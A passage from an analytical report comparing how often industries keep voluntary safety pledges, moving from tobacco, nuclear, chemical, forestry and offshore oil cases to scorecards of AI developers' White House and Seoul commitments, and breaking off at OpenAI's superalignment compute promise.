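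The unions used the clause in 2016 to bring cases against two brands, whose names remain confidential. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers complete repairs on time or helped to make the work affordable. Both brands settled, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $300,000 to a fund the unions ran for workers and $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 a factory, which is a small sum for a multinational. Still, the unions had made a company pay over a safety promise, which readers of the Frank Statement and people living near Responsible Care companies' plants could not do.

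By the schemes' own counts, the Alliance's factories repaired a larger share of hazards than the Accord's, contrary to what one might expect. When the Accord's five years ended in 2018, its factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards that inspectors first identified. The Alliance's had fixed 93% by the end of that year, but the Alliance had several more months and fewer than half as many factories. Both schemes also told their members to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, which can raise a repair rate without making any building safer. For example, if 90 factories have fixed everything and ten have fixed nothing, dropping those ten raises the rate from 90% to 100%.

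Some factories supplied brands in both groups, so the Accord's stricter terms may have helped the Alliance's figures too. Factories outside both schemes, which were the Bangladeshi government's responsibility, progressed far more slowly. Many were small workshops without a large foreign customer, so they are a poor baseline, but the difference was large enough to suggest that pressure from buyers mattered. Both schemes had independent engineers, public inspection reports and the power to cut off a supplier's orders, so the comparison is weak evidence about promises that have none of these. It also doesn't show that the arbitration clause was useless, since the clause was meant to make brands keep their commitments if they lost interest, and most never did.

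### What base rate to use

A base rate is the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way, and a forecaster can start from it before looking at the details of a new case. The climate study has the best figures for pledges with no penalty and no required audit, but the rate depends on how one counts the companies that went silent.

| Treatment of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared | Share of companies that met their targets |
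|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 of 721, or 88% |
| Assume that 63.2% missed | About 751 of 1,041, or 72% |
| Assume that all missed | 633 of 1,041, or 61% |

An industry association that surveyed only the companies still reporting would get the first figure, which would be misleading. The second is a rough estimate because it extends a rate that Jiang and colleagues could calculate for only some of the companies. A forecaster knowing only that a pledge is modest, numerical and has a deadline might reasonably start with a 60 to 70% chance that the company will keep it. The chance that the company will openly report a failure is much lower, about one in twelve.

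Pledges change conduct far less often than companies comply with them. Studies of 33/50, the other American programmes and Responsible Care's emissions record found some modest benefits, many effects indistinguishable from zero, and a few cases in which members did worse. The best starting assumption is that an unaudited pledge changes conduct slightly or not at all. The compliance rate can still be 60 to 70% if, as seems likely, many companies promise what they already expected to do.

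Neither figure is a safe estimate for another industry. Among the climate targets, about 70% of companies in lower-emission industries reported success, against 56% in higher-emission ones, where cuts are harder to make. In the energy sector, about 39% of companies let their targets disappear. If the rate varies this much within one kind of promise, it could vary much more between different kinds, such as promises to cut electricity use and promises to withdraw a profitable product.

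An average also hides how often companies keep the promises that matter most. Suppose that companies keep 90% of their cheap promises and 20% of their expensive ones. An industry that makes eight cheap promises for every two expensive ones will keep 76% of them. An industry that makes equal numbers of each will keep 55%, although its companies are no less honest. Using the first industry's 76% to predict whether a company will keep an expensive promise would overstate the chance by 56 percentage points.

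The pledges in these samples got more scrutiny than many do. Companies in 33/50 were legally required to report their releases to the government, and the companies with climate targets had answered a detailed survey every year. Outsiders could also measure what both groups had promised. Many safety pledges contain no number or deadline, so researchers cannot calculate how often companies keep them. The rate is probably lower than 60%, because a company that breaks such a pledge has even less reason to fear that anyone will notice.

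## Comparing the cases: which features went with kept pledges

The tobacco, nuclear, chemical and forestry cases suggest six features that a forecaster might use to adjust a pledge's base rate up or down: a promise specific enough to check, outside inspection, results that reach people who can react, a sanction, a government ready to step in, and a small group of similar companies that all suffer when one of them fails.

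### Coding the four cases

Anyone who codes these cases already knows how they turned out, so they can easily find a feature in a kept pledge and overlook the same feature in a broken one. Fixed coding rules reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

| Feature | Yes, if | Partly, if |
|---|---|---|
| Specific promise | An outsider with the facts could say whether a company had kept its main promise | Only lesser promises were that clear |
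| Outside inspection | People from outside the company and its trade association visited sites and judged the work | They checked only management systems |
| Known results | Customers, insurers, rival executives or the public learned how each company had done | They learned only about the industry as a whole |
| Sanction | Companies that did badly paid for it in money or sales | A penalty existed, but nobody is known to have paid it |
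| Government backstop | A regulator could stop the conduct the pledge covered | It could stop only some of that conduct |
| Few similar members | A few dozen similar companies at most, all of which one failure would hurt | Only some of this was true |

In the next table, a question mark means that a reasonable person could code the cell differently.

| | Frank Statement | INPO | Responsible Care, 1989–2004 | FSC |
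|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific promise | Partly: the committee, but not putting health first | Yes?: a written standard, applied by judgement | No: each company decided how much to do | Yes: acres, feet and tree heights |
| Outside inspection | No | Yes?: engineers, many from other members | Partly: optional reviews of management systems | Yes?: auditors whom the owner pays |
| Known results | No | Yes?: other chief executives and the insurer | Partly: mostly totals for all members | Yes: buyers see the label |
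| Sanction | No | Yes: higher insurance premiums | Partly?: a power to expel, unused by 2000 | Yes: lost certificates |
| Government backstop | Partly?: advertising only | Yes: the NRC could close a plant | Partly: many releases were legal | Partly: forestry laws ask for less |
| Few similar members | Yes: 14 sponsors, one product | Yes: utilities with similar reactors | No: 130 to 191 varied companies | No: many landowners and companies |
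| Outcome | Kept the cheap promises, broke the main one | Plants improved, for several possible reasons | No benefit to emissions, perhaps fewer accidents | Less forest clearing in some countries, no detectable change in others |

INPO's inspections are the hardest to code. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, says that about a third of a typical team came from other plants for that one visit, and another third was on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether a body that the industry pays can be impartial. A reader who thinks it can't would code the cell "no".

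INPO also discourages box-ticking, so its grades depend on its inspectors' judgement. It keeps those grades within the industry. Once a year its president took the utilities' chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The insurer could read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. INPO therefore satisfies the rule on known results, but it would fail a rule that required public results.

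The other disputed cells matter less. Nash mentions reports that some chemical companies resigned from Responsible Care under pressure to improve, which could count as a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission had power over cigarette advertising in 1954 but not over what the companies did with their laboratory findings. The forestry column describes FSC, and a column for SFI in the 1990s would have looked much more like Responsible Care's.

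### What four cases cannot show

INPO and FSC have the better records, and both have a "yes" for a specific promise, outside inspection, known results and a sanction. The other two pledges don't have a "yes" for any of these. The table therefore supports all four features equally, but it gives no reason to think that a pledge needs all of them.

Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of those combinations. A feature could also match the outcomes by luck. One assigned to the four cases by coin toss would match perfectly one time in 16, and at least one of six such features would match about 32% of the time. Four matches would be very unlikely if the features were independent, but they tend to occur together. An organisation that sends inspectors, for example, usually needs a standard for them to apply and someone to receive their report.

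The table counts against the idea that a shared interest is enough to make companies keep their pledges. The cigarette companies were few, sold nearly the same product and stood to lose together, yet they broke their main promise. Their shared interest probably made the denials last longer, because a company that admitted the danger would have hurt all the others. Companies that share a reputation have a reason to hold one another to whatever they have agreed, including an agreement to stay silent about a danger.

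### Changes within a case

Comparing an industry with itself is more informative, because the product and most of the companies stay the same while one or two features change.

Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005 without setting emission limits or showing that it would expel members. Researchers found no detectable change in emissions or accidents. This is evidence against relying on audits alone, but the 2005 change only tested whether stricter audits helped companies that already had some review and peer pressure. Nash reports that about half of the members had already had their management systems reviewed by July 2000. In June 2000, the association had also decided to rank its 191 members on some aspects of the code and send the ranking to all of them.

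At Peach Bottom, INPO's inspections and the pressure from other utilities were in place well before the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, but the plant stayed in INPO's two lowest categories. The order added a large and immediate cost, and by the time the reactors restarted in 1989 the company's top executives had left. *Changing Business as Usual* gives INPO more of the credit. It says that INPO's inspectors reported employees sleeping on the job, that INPO's concerns prompted the order, and that the episode taught the industry that INPO had "a great deal of clout". But engineers at the plant had also complained to the NRC, and more than two years of INPO warnings had not fixed the problems before the order. The chapter also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, which may have become the practice later, but Peach Bottom ran for 15 months after receiving one.

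The same chapter describes two industries where regulators stepped back. Electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for managing coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating the ash. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks, and four years later its chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". These examples were chosen as warnings, so they are weak evidence of how often self-policing fails when regulators step back.

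In forestry, the sanction came from customers. After retailers began to ask for certificates in 1999, SFI strengthened its audits and governance but left its limit on clearcuts unchanged. The companies improved verification, which was what buyers were asking about. Campaigners were also pressing the industry directly in those years, so the changes may not have been due to retailers alone.

Nash describes a similar contrast within Responsible Care. A 1995 study of 16 mid-sized members found that the code's effect on the companies' own operations varied greatly. Some wrote down what they already did, while others called the code a "whole new way of thinking". Yet all 16 had begun to audit the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. A chemical company could drop a careless distributor, but nobody had comparable power over the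 chemical company. These are the companies' own accounts, but the distributors' behaviour supports them. The distributors' association made outside audits compulsory after its members grew tired of a separate inspection by every supplier. By April 2000 the auditors had completed more than 120 checks and found three companies that needed another. The low number of failures could mean that the distributors had improved or that the audit was easy to pass.

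### Rival explanations

INPO may have succeeded because most of its early members were utilities with local monopolies. State regulators set their prices and generally let them recover reasonable costs from customers, so a utility could pay for safety improvements without losing business to a cheaper rival.

This must have made INPO easier to set up and fund, but it can't be the whole explanation. The utilities had the same protection before 1979, yet officials Rees interviewed said each behaved like an "island unto itself" in those years. Philadelphia Electric had it too and resisted INPO for more than two years. After some states opened their electricity markets to competition, reactors across the country kept up their high output, but that is a weak test because competition also rewards high output. A better test would be whether reactor owners in those states became slower to make repairs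 that did not pay for themselves.

The cost of each promise explains the tobacco case more simply than the lack of an audit does. Putting customers' health first would have meant telling them to stop buying cigarettes, and the companies broke that promise. They kept the ones that cost them little, even though nobody was inspecting them. The same explanation fits the failure of the 1964 advertising code, though its fine was too small to show what a serious penalty would have done.

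The same reasoning, that companies keep the promises that cost them little, can be extended to all four cases. Many of INPO's improvements paid for themselves. Responsible Care offers a better comparison, because the same members may have reduced their accidents but did not reduce their emissions relative to other companies, though both promises fell under the same code and carried the same weak penalties. The six features cannot explain this difference, because they were much the same for both promises. A possible explanation is cost, since accidents are far more expensive for a company than legal emissions. This comparison depends on the estimate of the reduction in accidents, which is uncertain.

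FSC is the main exception, since its rules reduce the amount of timber a landowner can cut. Companies accept this because some buyers insist on the label. A sanction can make a promise worth keeping, but only if it costs the company more than compliance. The features should therefore matter most for promises of moderate cost. Companies will keep many promises that cost little without them, and no trade association could have imposed a penalty large enough to make cigarette companies give up their customers.

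### An INPO for offshore oil

These ideas can be tested on a fifth industry, oil. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started a spill of more than four million barrels. In January 2011 the presidential commission that investigated, led by Bob Graham and William Reilly, recommended that the industry create its own safety institute based on INPO's principles.

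BP's record shows that a specific promise, even one an outsider can check, is not enough if it leaves out a dangerous part of the business. In its sustainability review for 2009, BP repeated its goal of "no accidents, no harm to people" and reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. The Deepwater Horizon commission later found that the company had concentrated on injuries to individual workers and neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, BP agreed to have an independent expert monitor its American refineries. He found that they had met virtually all their safety milestones for 2009 on schedule. Those milestones did not cover offshore drilling, and BP's Macondo well blew out less than four months after the year ended.

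The commission thought the nuclear model would suit oil for several reasons. The spill had hurt companies that had nothing to do with it, partly because the government stopped all deepwater drilling, so every company had an interest in how the worst ones behaved. The industry could afford an institute and could pay experts more than a government agency could. The government owned the seabed and could make membership in the institute a condition of drilling there.

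The commission also did not accept that the danger lay in the work itself. From 2004 to 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. Graham and Reilly (2011), in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, added that the United States had the highest reported death rate among five comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate. They took this as a sign that American companies were failing to report many injuries, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's own figures.

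The commission also noted differences between the two industries. INPO dealt with 26 utilities and 66 fixed sites, with reactors of a few known designs. Oil companies ranged from global corporations to small independents, moved their rigs and kept changing their technology. They also had trade secrets to protect and feared that joint safety work might expose them to antitrust claims. The commission pointed out that nuclear utilities had been fragmented too before Three Mile Island. This is a fair response to the concern about fragmentation but not to the one about trade secrets, since the utilities had hardly any.

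### The trade association's safety center

The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which lobbied for the industry and wrote its safety standards. One industry representative said that API's standards had come to represent the "lowest common denominator". The government had adopted many of them as regulations.

API had already shown how a voluntary standard can pre-empt a law. According to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023), the federal offshore regulator began work in 1991 on a rule requiring companies to have safety management programmes. API asked it to wait while the industry wrote its own standard, which API published in 1993 as voluntary guidance. When the regulator tried again in 2006 and 2009, API argued that the industry had an admirable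 safety record and that the programmes should stay voluntary. The regulator issued the rule in October 2010, six months after the explosion, and based it on API's text.

In March 2011 API responded to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill by founding the Center for Offshore Safety. The table's proposals come from *Changing Business as Usual* and the commission's recommendations, and the facts about the Center come from Delimatsis and colleagues.

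| What the commission proposed | What the industry set up |
|---|---|
| An institute separate from API | A unit of API, which approves its board members, charter and annual plans |
| Participation that the regulator might later make compulsory | 18 members in March 2021, including 11 of about 60 operators and 3 of 17 drilling contractors |
| Audits by the institute's staff and experts on loan | Accreditation of outside firms, which audit the operators |
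| Annual meetings that compare companies' safety records, with scores sent to boards and insurers | Reports that pool data from companies, which share it in confidence |

The commission had also proposed that the government require companies taking on new leases to join the institute or agree to audits, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023). The government made audits compulsory, but not membership. In 2016 the National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* again called for a body separate from API in which every offshore company would take part. The Center's director, Charlie Williams, replied that he would "love for everybody to be a member" but that companies could use its methods without joining, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*.

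The Center has improved the audits. In the first round, auditors' methods varied so much that the regulator could not judge many of the companies' programmes. The Center set common standards, and in 2015 it became the only body that accredits the auditors. Later reports were more consistent, but the companies' programmes still fell well short. In the 52 programmes audited by 2019, more than 60% of the deficiencies were in the same five areas that had caused trouble in the previous round, including hazard analysis and the condition of equipment. Half of all deficiencies arose because companies had not put their written policies into practice.

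The regulator has mainly punished late paperwork. In 2013 it acted against 12 operators and ordered five of them to halt operations because they had not submitted their audits and audit plans. This heavy penalty gives companies a reason to submit audits on time rather than to do well in them. Delimatsis and colleagues also found no rule that keeps auditors independent of the operators they audit.

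No one can yet say whether all this has made a major accident less likely. The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) counts the Center among several "strong, positive improvements" since 2010 and says that its members represent more than 60% of offshore operations. But it describes the Center's safety indicators as mixed and calls the industry's data too immature for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Williams, who by then had retired as the Center's director but still consulted for it, sat on the committee, and the National Academies disclosed this as a conflict of interest. His role probably makes the committee's criticisms more reliable than its praise, though he was only one member.

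Any improvement could also have come from the new regulations, better equipment or the closure of more than 1,800 old wells. In *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 56*, the US Chemical Safety Board considers API's latest standard strong enough to prevent future accidents or limit their harm, provided that companies follow it. The audits suggest that this is harder than writing a strong standard.

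The offshore case is therefore better evidence of how an industry chooses a self-regulator than of how well one works. Oil companies had suffered a disaster together and had the money for an institute like INPO, but they set up one with much less power over them. This makes it harder to read the features in the table as causes. Companies that mean to keep a promise may be more willing to accept inspectors and penalties. If so, those features would help predict conduct even if they didn't change it.

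### Conditions that scholars proposed

Gunningham and Rees (1997) put more weight on an industry's shared values, and on arrangements that make companies answer to one another and to outsiders. INPO fits their account well, and offshore oil fits it as the opposite case. In 2011 the commission found no broadly shared culture of safety among the oil companies, and in 2023 the National Academies reported that the industry as a whole had still not embraced one. Shared values are hard to use for forecasting, though, because the cigarette companies also had strong common norms, and an observer might not have known what those norms required until the documents came out.

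Nash's conditions are easier to check in advance. She proposed that a code's effectiveness depends on how ambitious its goals are, whether it requires actions that match them, and how strongly the association monitors and punishes its members. Required actions, monitoring and punishment correspond closely to features in the table. Ambition is a useful addition, because a company can easily keep a specific, well-inspected promise to do very little.

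She also suggested that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. The evidence from the chemical distributors and the timber suppliers supports this. Nobody has properly tried it offshore, where contractors do at least 80% of the work but the regulator can require safety management programmes only from the operators. The commission wanted members of the institute to make their contractors follow its safety rules. An oil company could go further and hire only rigs whose owners had joined the Center, which would give the other 14 drilling contractors a commercial reason to join.

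## Scorecards of AI developers' commitments

The AI industry's main collective pledges did not provide for inspections or penalties. Outsiders have therefore had to judge compliance largely by what the companies publish, and several groups have turned the results into scores.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the first pledge to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight commitments. The last column of the table gives the points each commitment is worth in the scorecard described below.

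| Commitment | What the companies promised | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts probe models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking | 3 |
| Information sharing | To exchange information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 |
| Model weights | To protect the files that contain a trained model from thieves and insiders | 3 |
| Outside reports | To reward people who find flaws | 2 |
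| Provenance | To mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 |
| Public reporting | To publish models' abilities, limits and safety test results | 7 |
| Research on social risks | To support safety teams, privacy and child protection | 4 |
| Society's challenges | To apply AI to problems such as cancer and teach people about it | 3 |

The pledge had no deadlines. The White House said the companies would undertake the commitments immediately, and the commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so it required almost nothing of a company with weaker models. In September the White House changed the pledge to apply to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

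Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, including nine that had already signed the White House pledge. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and xAI from the United States. The eight Seoul commitments covered risk management, accountability and transparency. They were more demanding than the White House pledge in two ways. The companies had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

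Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the deadline required little of them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the month of the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. The timing suggests that the deadline had some effect on these four, though they might eventually have published something without it.

### From wording to score

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the pledge, and gave each company one point or zero on each indicator. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

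One indicator concerns the companies' promise of "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. To earn the point, a company had to show publicly that it restricted access to the weights themselves, not just to data or code.

| Company | What the researchers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A description of a service that controls staff access to sensitive resources, including weights | 1 |
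| Anthropic | A policy on managing access that did not specifically cover weights | 0 |
| Amazon | No relevant evidence | 0 |
| Palantir | No sign that it develops frontier models | 1, by default |

Anthropic's zero on this indicator reflects the wording of one document. Anthropic had written elsewhere that it was introducing two-party controls to protect its model weights, which earned it a point on a neighbouring indicator. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that Palantir guards model weights better than Anthropic does.

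Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the rest. If the two scorers had awarded points at random, at the same rate as the study, they would have agreed about half the time, so the criteria clearly helped. But the criteria still left a good deal to judgement, mostly because the pledge was vague.

### What the scores were

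OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%.

| Promise | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 |
| List inappropriate uses of their models | 15 |
| Share non-public information on risks with governments | 2 |
| Red-team for every danger named in the pledge | 2 |
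| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The highest-scoring promises require little of companies. A company that reports what its model can do is also advertising it, and all 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency runs. This resembles the pattern in the older industries, where companies kept their least demanding promises first. But the lowest-scoring promises are also harder to document, so the scores alone cannot show which ones the companies neglected.

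Versions of the study give different overall averages. The conference's web page gives 52%, from an early version of the abstract. The published paper gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results section. The 53.3% figure is the one to cite, because it comes with the detailed results and the revised full version rounds it to 53%.

The company scores listed in the published text actually average 52.5%. Most of the difference seems to come from Palantir, which the text lists at 36.7%, or 11 points. In the full version's table, Palantir has 14 points, including three given by default for protecting model weights.

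The same three points explain a larger discrepancy in the scores for securing model weights. Without them, the 16 companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points, or 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. With them, the companies earned 11 points, or 22.9%, and 10 scored zero. Wang and colleagues report the lower percentage in their abstract and the higher one in their results. The lower one is more useful, since a company should not get credit for protecting something it doesn't have. Weight security was the lowest-scoring commitment on either figure.

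Default points had a bigger effect on provenance scores. Fourteen companies got full marks, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce audio or images. Palantir earned half of its 14 points by default.

### When companies say nothing

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the company may have done the work without disclosing it. They also acknowledge that it might have good reasons, because details of its security could help a thief and it may have no right to publish what it has shared with a government.

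They defend their method on the grounds that the companies made these promises publicly and say they favour transparency. One aim of the pledge was to earn the public's trust, which is difficult without disclosure. They also note that each point for protecting model weights was earned by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping anyone steal the weights.

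These are good reasons for companies to disclose more, but they do not show that a company that disclosed nothing broke its commitments. Companies promised disclosure only in the commitment on public reporting, which accounts for seven of the 30 points. A company could score zero on the other 23 points and still have kept the commitments they cover.

Some companies published their own accounts of how they had met the commitments, and the researchers rejected a few of their claims. Meta counted its public reports on its models as information sharing. The researchers credited those reports under public reporting instead, because they required information sharing to go beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but had not specified that the bounty covered its AI systems. The dispute with Meta is partly about what the commitment meant,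 which the White House's three-page document does not make clear.

A scorecard can also overrate a company, because a company can publish a policy and not follow it. The researchers credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research by developing its safety framework, and neither company's point required evidence of what happened afterwards.

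Suppose six of ten companies restrict access to their model weights, and three of the six publish a policy saying so. A seventh company publishes such a policy but ignores it. A scorecard that gives a point for each published policy would show 40% compliance, when the true rate is 60%. Three of the four companies with a point would restrict access, compared with three of the six without one. A point would therefore raise the estimated chance that a company was keeping this promise from 60% to 75%, and a zero would lower it only to 50%.

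The best check on the method so far is a 2024 enquiry by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä for MIT Technology Review. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information, which Wang and colleagues consider largely consistent with their results. But her evidence also came mostly from the companies, so both assessments could be wrong in the same way.

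### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the first group's two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be selection bias.

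Wang and colleagues also report that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored far higher than the other companies, at 74.4% against 40.7%. This is almost the same comparison as the one between early and later signatories, since six of the seven early signatories were members and none of the later ones were. The exception, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average for the September group. This is only one case, but it gives no sign that signing early helped a company outside the forum.

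Forum membership by itself also earned a company two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a body that shares information on risks. The remaining gap could easily reflect differences in size and type of business. The forum's members build leading models and have the staff to write long technical reports on them. Several of the September signatories mainly sell software or services that use AI, and the researchers doubt that promises about model weights made much sense for some of them.

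The study cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did, because it did not score companies that never signed or the signatories before they signed. The researchers looked for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, six months before the first signatures, so OpenAI earned two points for a bug bounty it had launched that April. The 33/50 programme had a similar weakness, since participants could count cuts they had already made. A better study would apply the same 30 indicators to the signatories as they stood in June 2023, and to developers such as xAI and Mistral that never signed.

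### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which contains grades for companies on safety in general, whether or not they have made commitments. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven volunteer experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

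The seven experts used news reports, outside research, the companies' own documents and their answers to a survey. A company therefore cannot fully control its grade by choosing what to publish, as it largely could with the White House score. But a letter grade depends more on the grader's opinion than a point for a specific disclosure does. One of the experts, Sneha Revanur, leads the advocacy group Encode, and a different panel might have been more lenient.

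| Company | Signed at Seoul | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade and score | Safety framework grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F (0.65) | D |
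| DeepSeek | No | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

The scores run from 0 to 4.3, and small differences can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. xAI received an F with a score 0.05 below the D- boundary.

In a rough comparison of framework grades on the institute's scale, the seven Seoul signatories average about 1.5 and the two non-signatories 0.35. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had frameworks before Seoul, the signatories' average falls to 0.85. Two non-signatories are far too few to tell whether the remaining difference is meaningful. Mistral signed and got an F, and Alibaba got the same grade as Z.ai, although only Z.ai signed.

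The three highest-ranked companies all did best in information sharing and worst in existential safety, which concerns their preparations for AI that people can no longer control. Anthropic, for example, got a B+ for the first and a D+ for the second. The panel called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

A company can also receive a high grade after weakening a promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits, yet they received the four highest grades for safety frameworks. This is reasonable if the panel was comparing current frameworks with one another, since a weakened framework can still be better than a rival's. But a forecaster predicting whether a company will keep a promise would learn more from the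 changes to its framework than from its grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

The index's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). A company with poor governance could have a harmless chatbot, and someone could find a way to misuse a model even if the company that made it has good governance.

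### Changes between editions

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment, in 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and the other five got D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The Winter 2025 edition covered eight companies, and the Summer 2026 edition covered nine.

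| Edition | Companies | Highest grade | Meta's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | C | F |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | C+ | D |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | C+ | D+ |

Meta has improved in each of these editions, but the rest of the industry has shown no clear trend. Between the last two editions, only Meta's overall grade rose, while four companies' grades fell. These changes are hard to interpret because experts may expect more as models become more dangerous. A company whose precautions stayed the same could then get a lower grade each year, and might well deserve it.

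### Do the scorecards agree?

Four companies appear in both studies, counting Google DeepMind as Google. Wang and colleagues ranked them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Future of Life Institute's panel put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI but otherwise agreed. The agreement is mildly reassuring, since the panel used wider evidence and graded the companies 18 months later. However, both scorecards give credit for disclosure, so a company that documents its work thoroughly will tend to do well in both.

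The scorecards disagree much more about how good the companies are. One gave OpenAI 83%, which is the share of a list of promises, many of them easy, for which it had published evidence. Another gave it a C, which reflects experts' opinion of how its precautions compare with what they think the technology requires. Neither grade measures whether OpenAI keeps its word.

Other scorecards focus more explicitly on transparency. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which Wang and colleagues based their method, has 100 indicators of what developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telephone companies on their treatment of users since 2015. A researcher who read the group's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups concluded that its 2018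 index had given campaigners clear and newsworthy information.

Scorecards may influence companies by giving their critics grades to cite. The Future of Life Institute hopes its grades will put pressure on companies' reputations, and some evidence suggests that developers are paying attention. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the Winter 2025 edition, the first time so many had taken part. But answering a survey requires far less of a developer than delaying a model, and it can improve the developer's grade.

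## AI commitments that became costly to keep

Companies earn most of the points on the scorecards by publishing something, which seldom requires much sacrifice. But frontier AI developers have also made promises that later stood in the way of a product, a training run or a lead over rivals. Those occasions tested whether the developers would keep their promises when that meant giving something up.

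The episodes ended in different ways. A company breaches a promise if it fails to do what it said while the promise is in force. In an announced revision, the company openly changes the wording before the promise comes due. A promise lapses if the company stops acting or reporting on it without saying so, as happened with Finnair's climate target for 2020. An announced revision is more honest than a breach or a lapse, but a forecaster who relied on the original promise will be wrong in all three cases.

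### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. From the start, keeping this promise meant giving the team chips that could otherwise have trained or run products.

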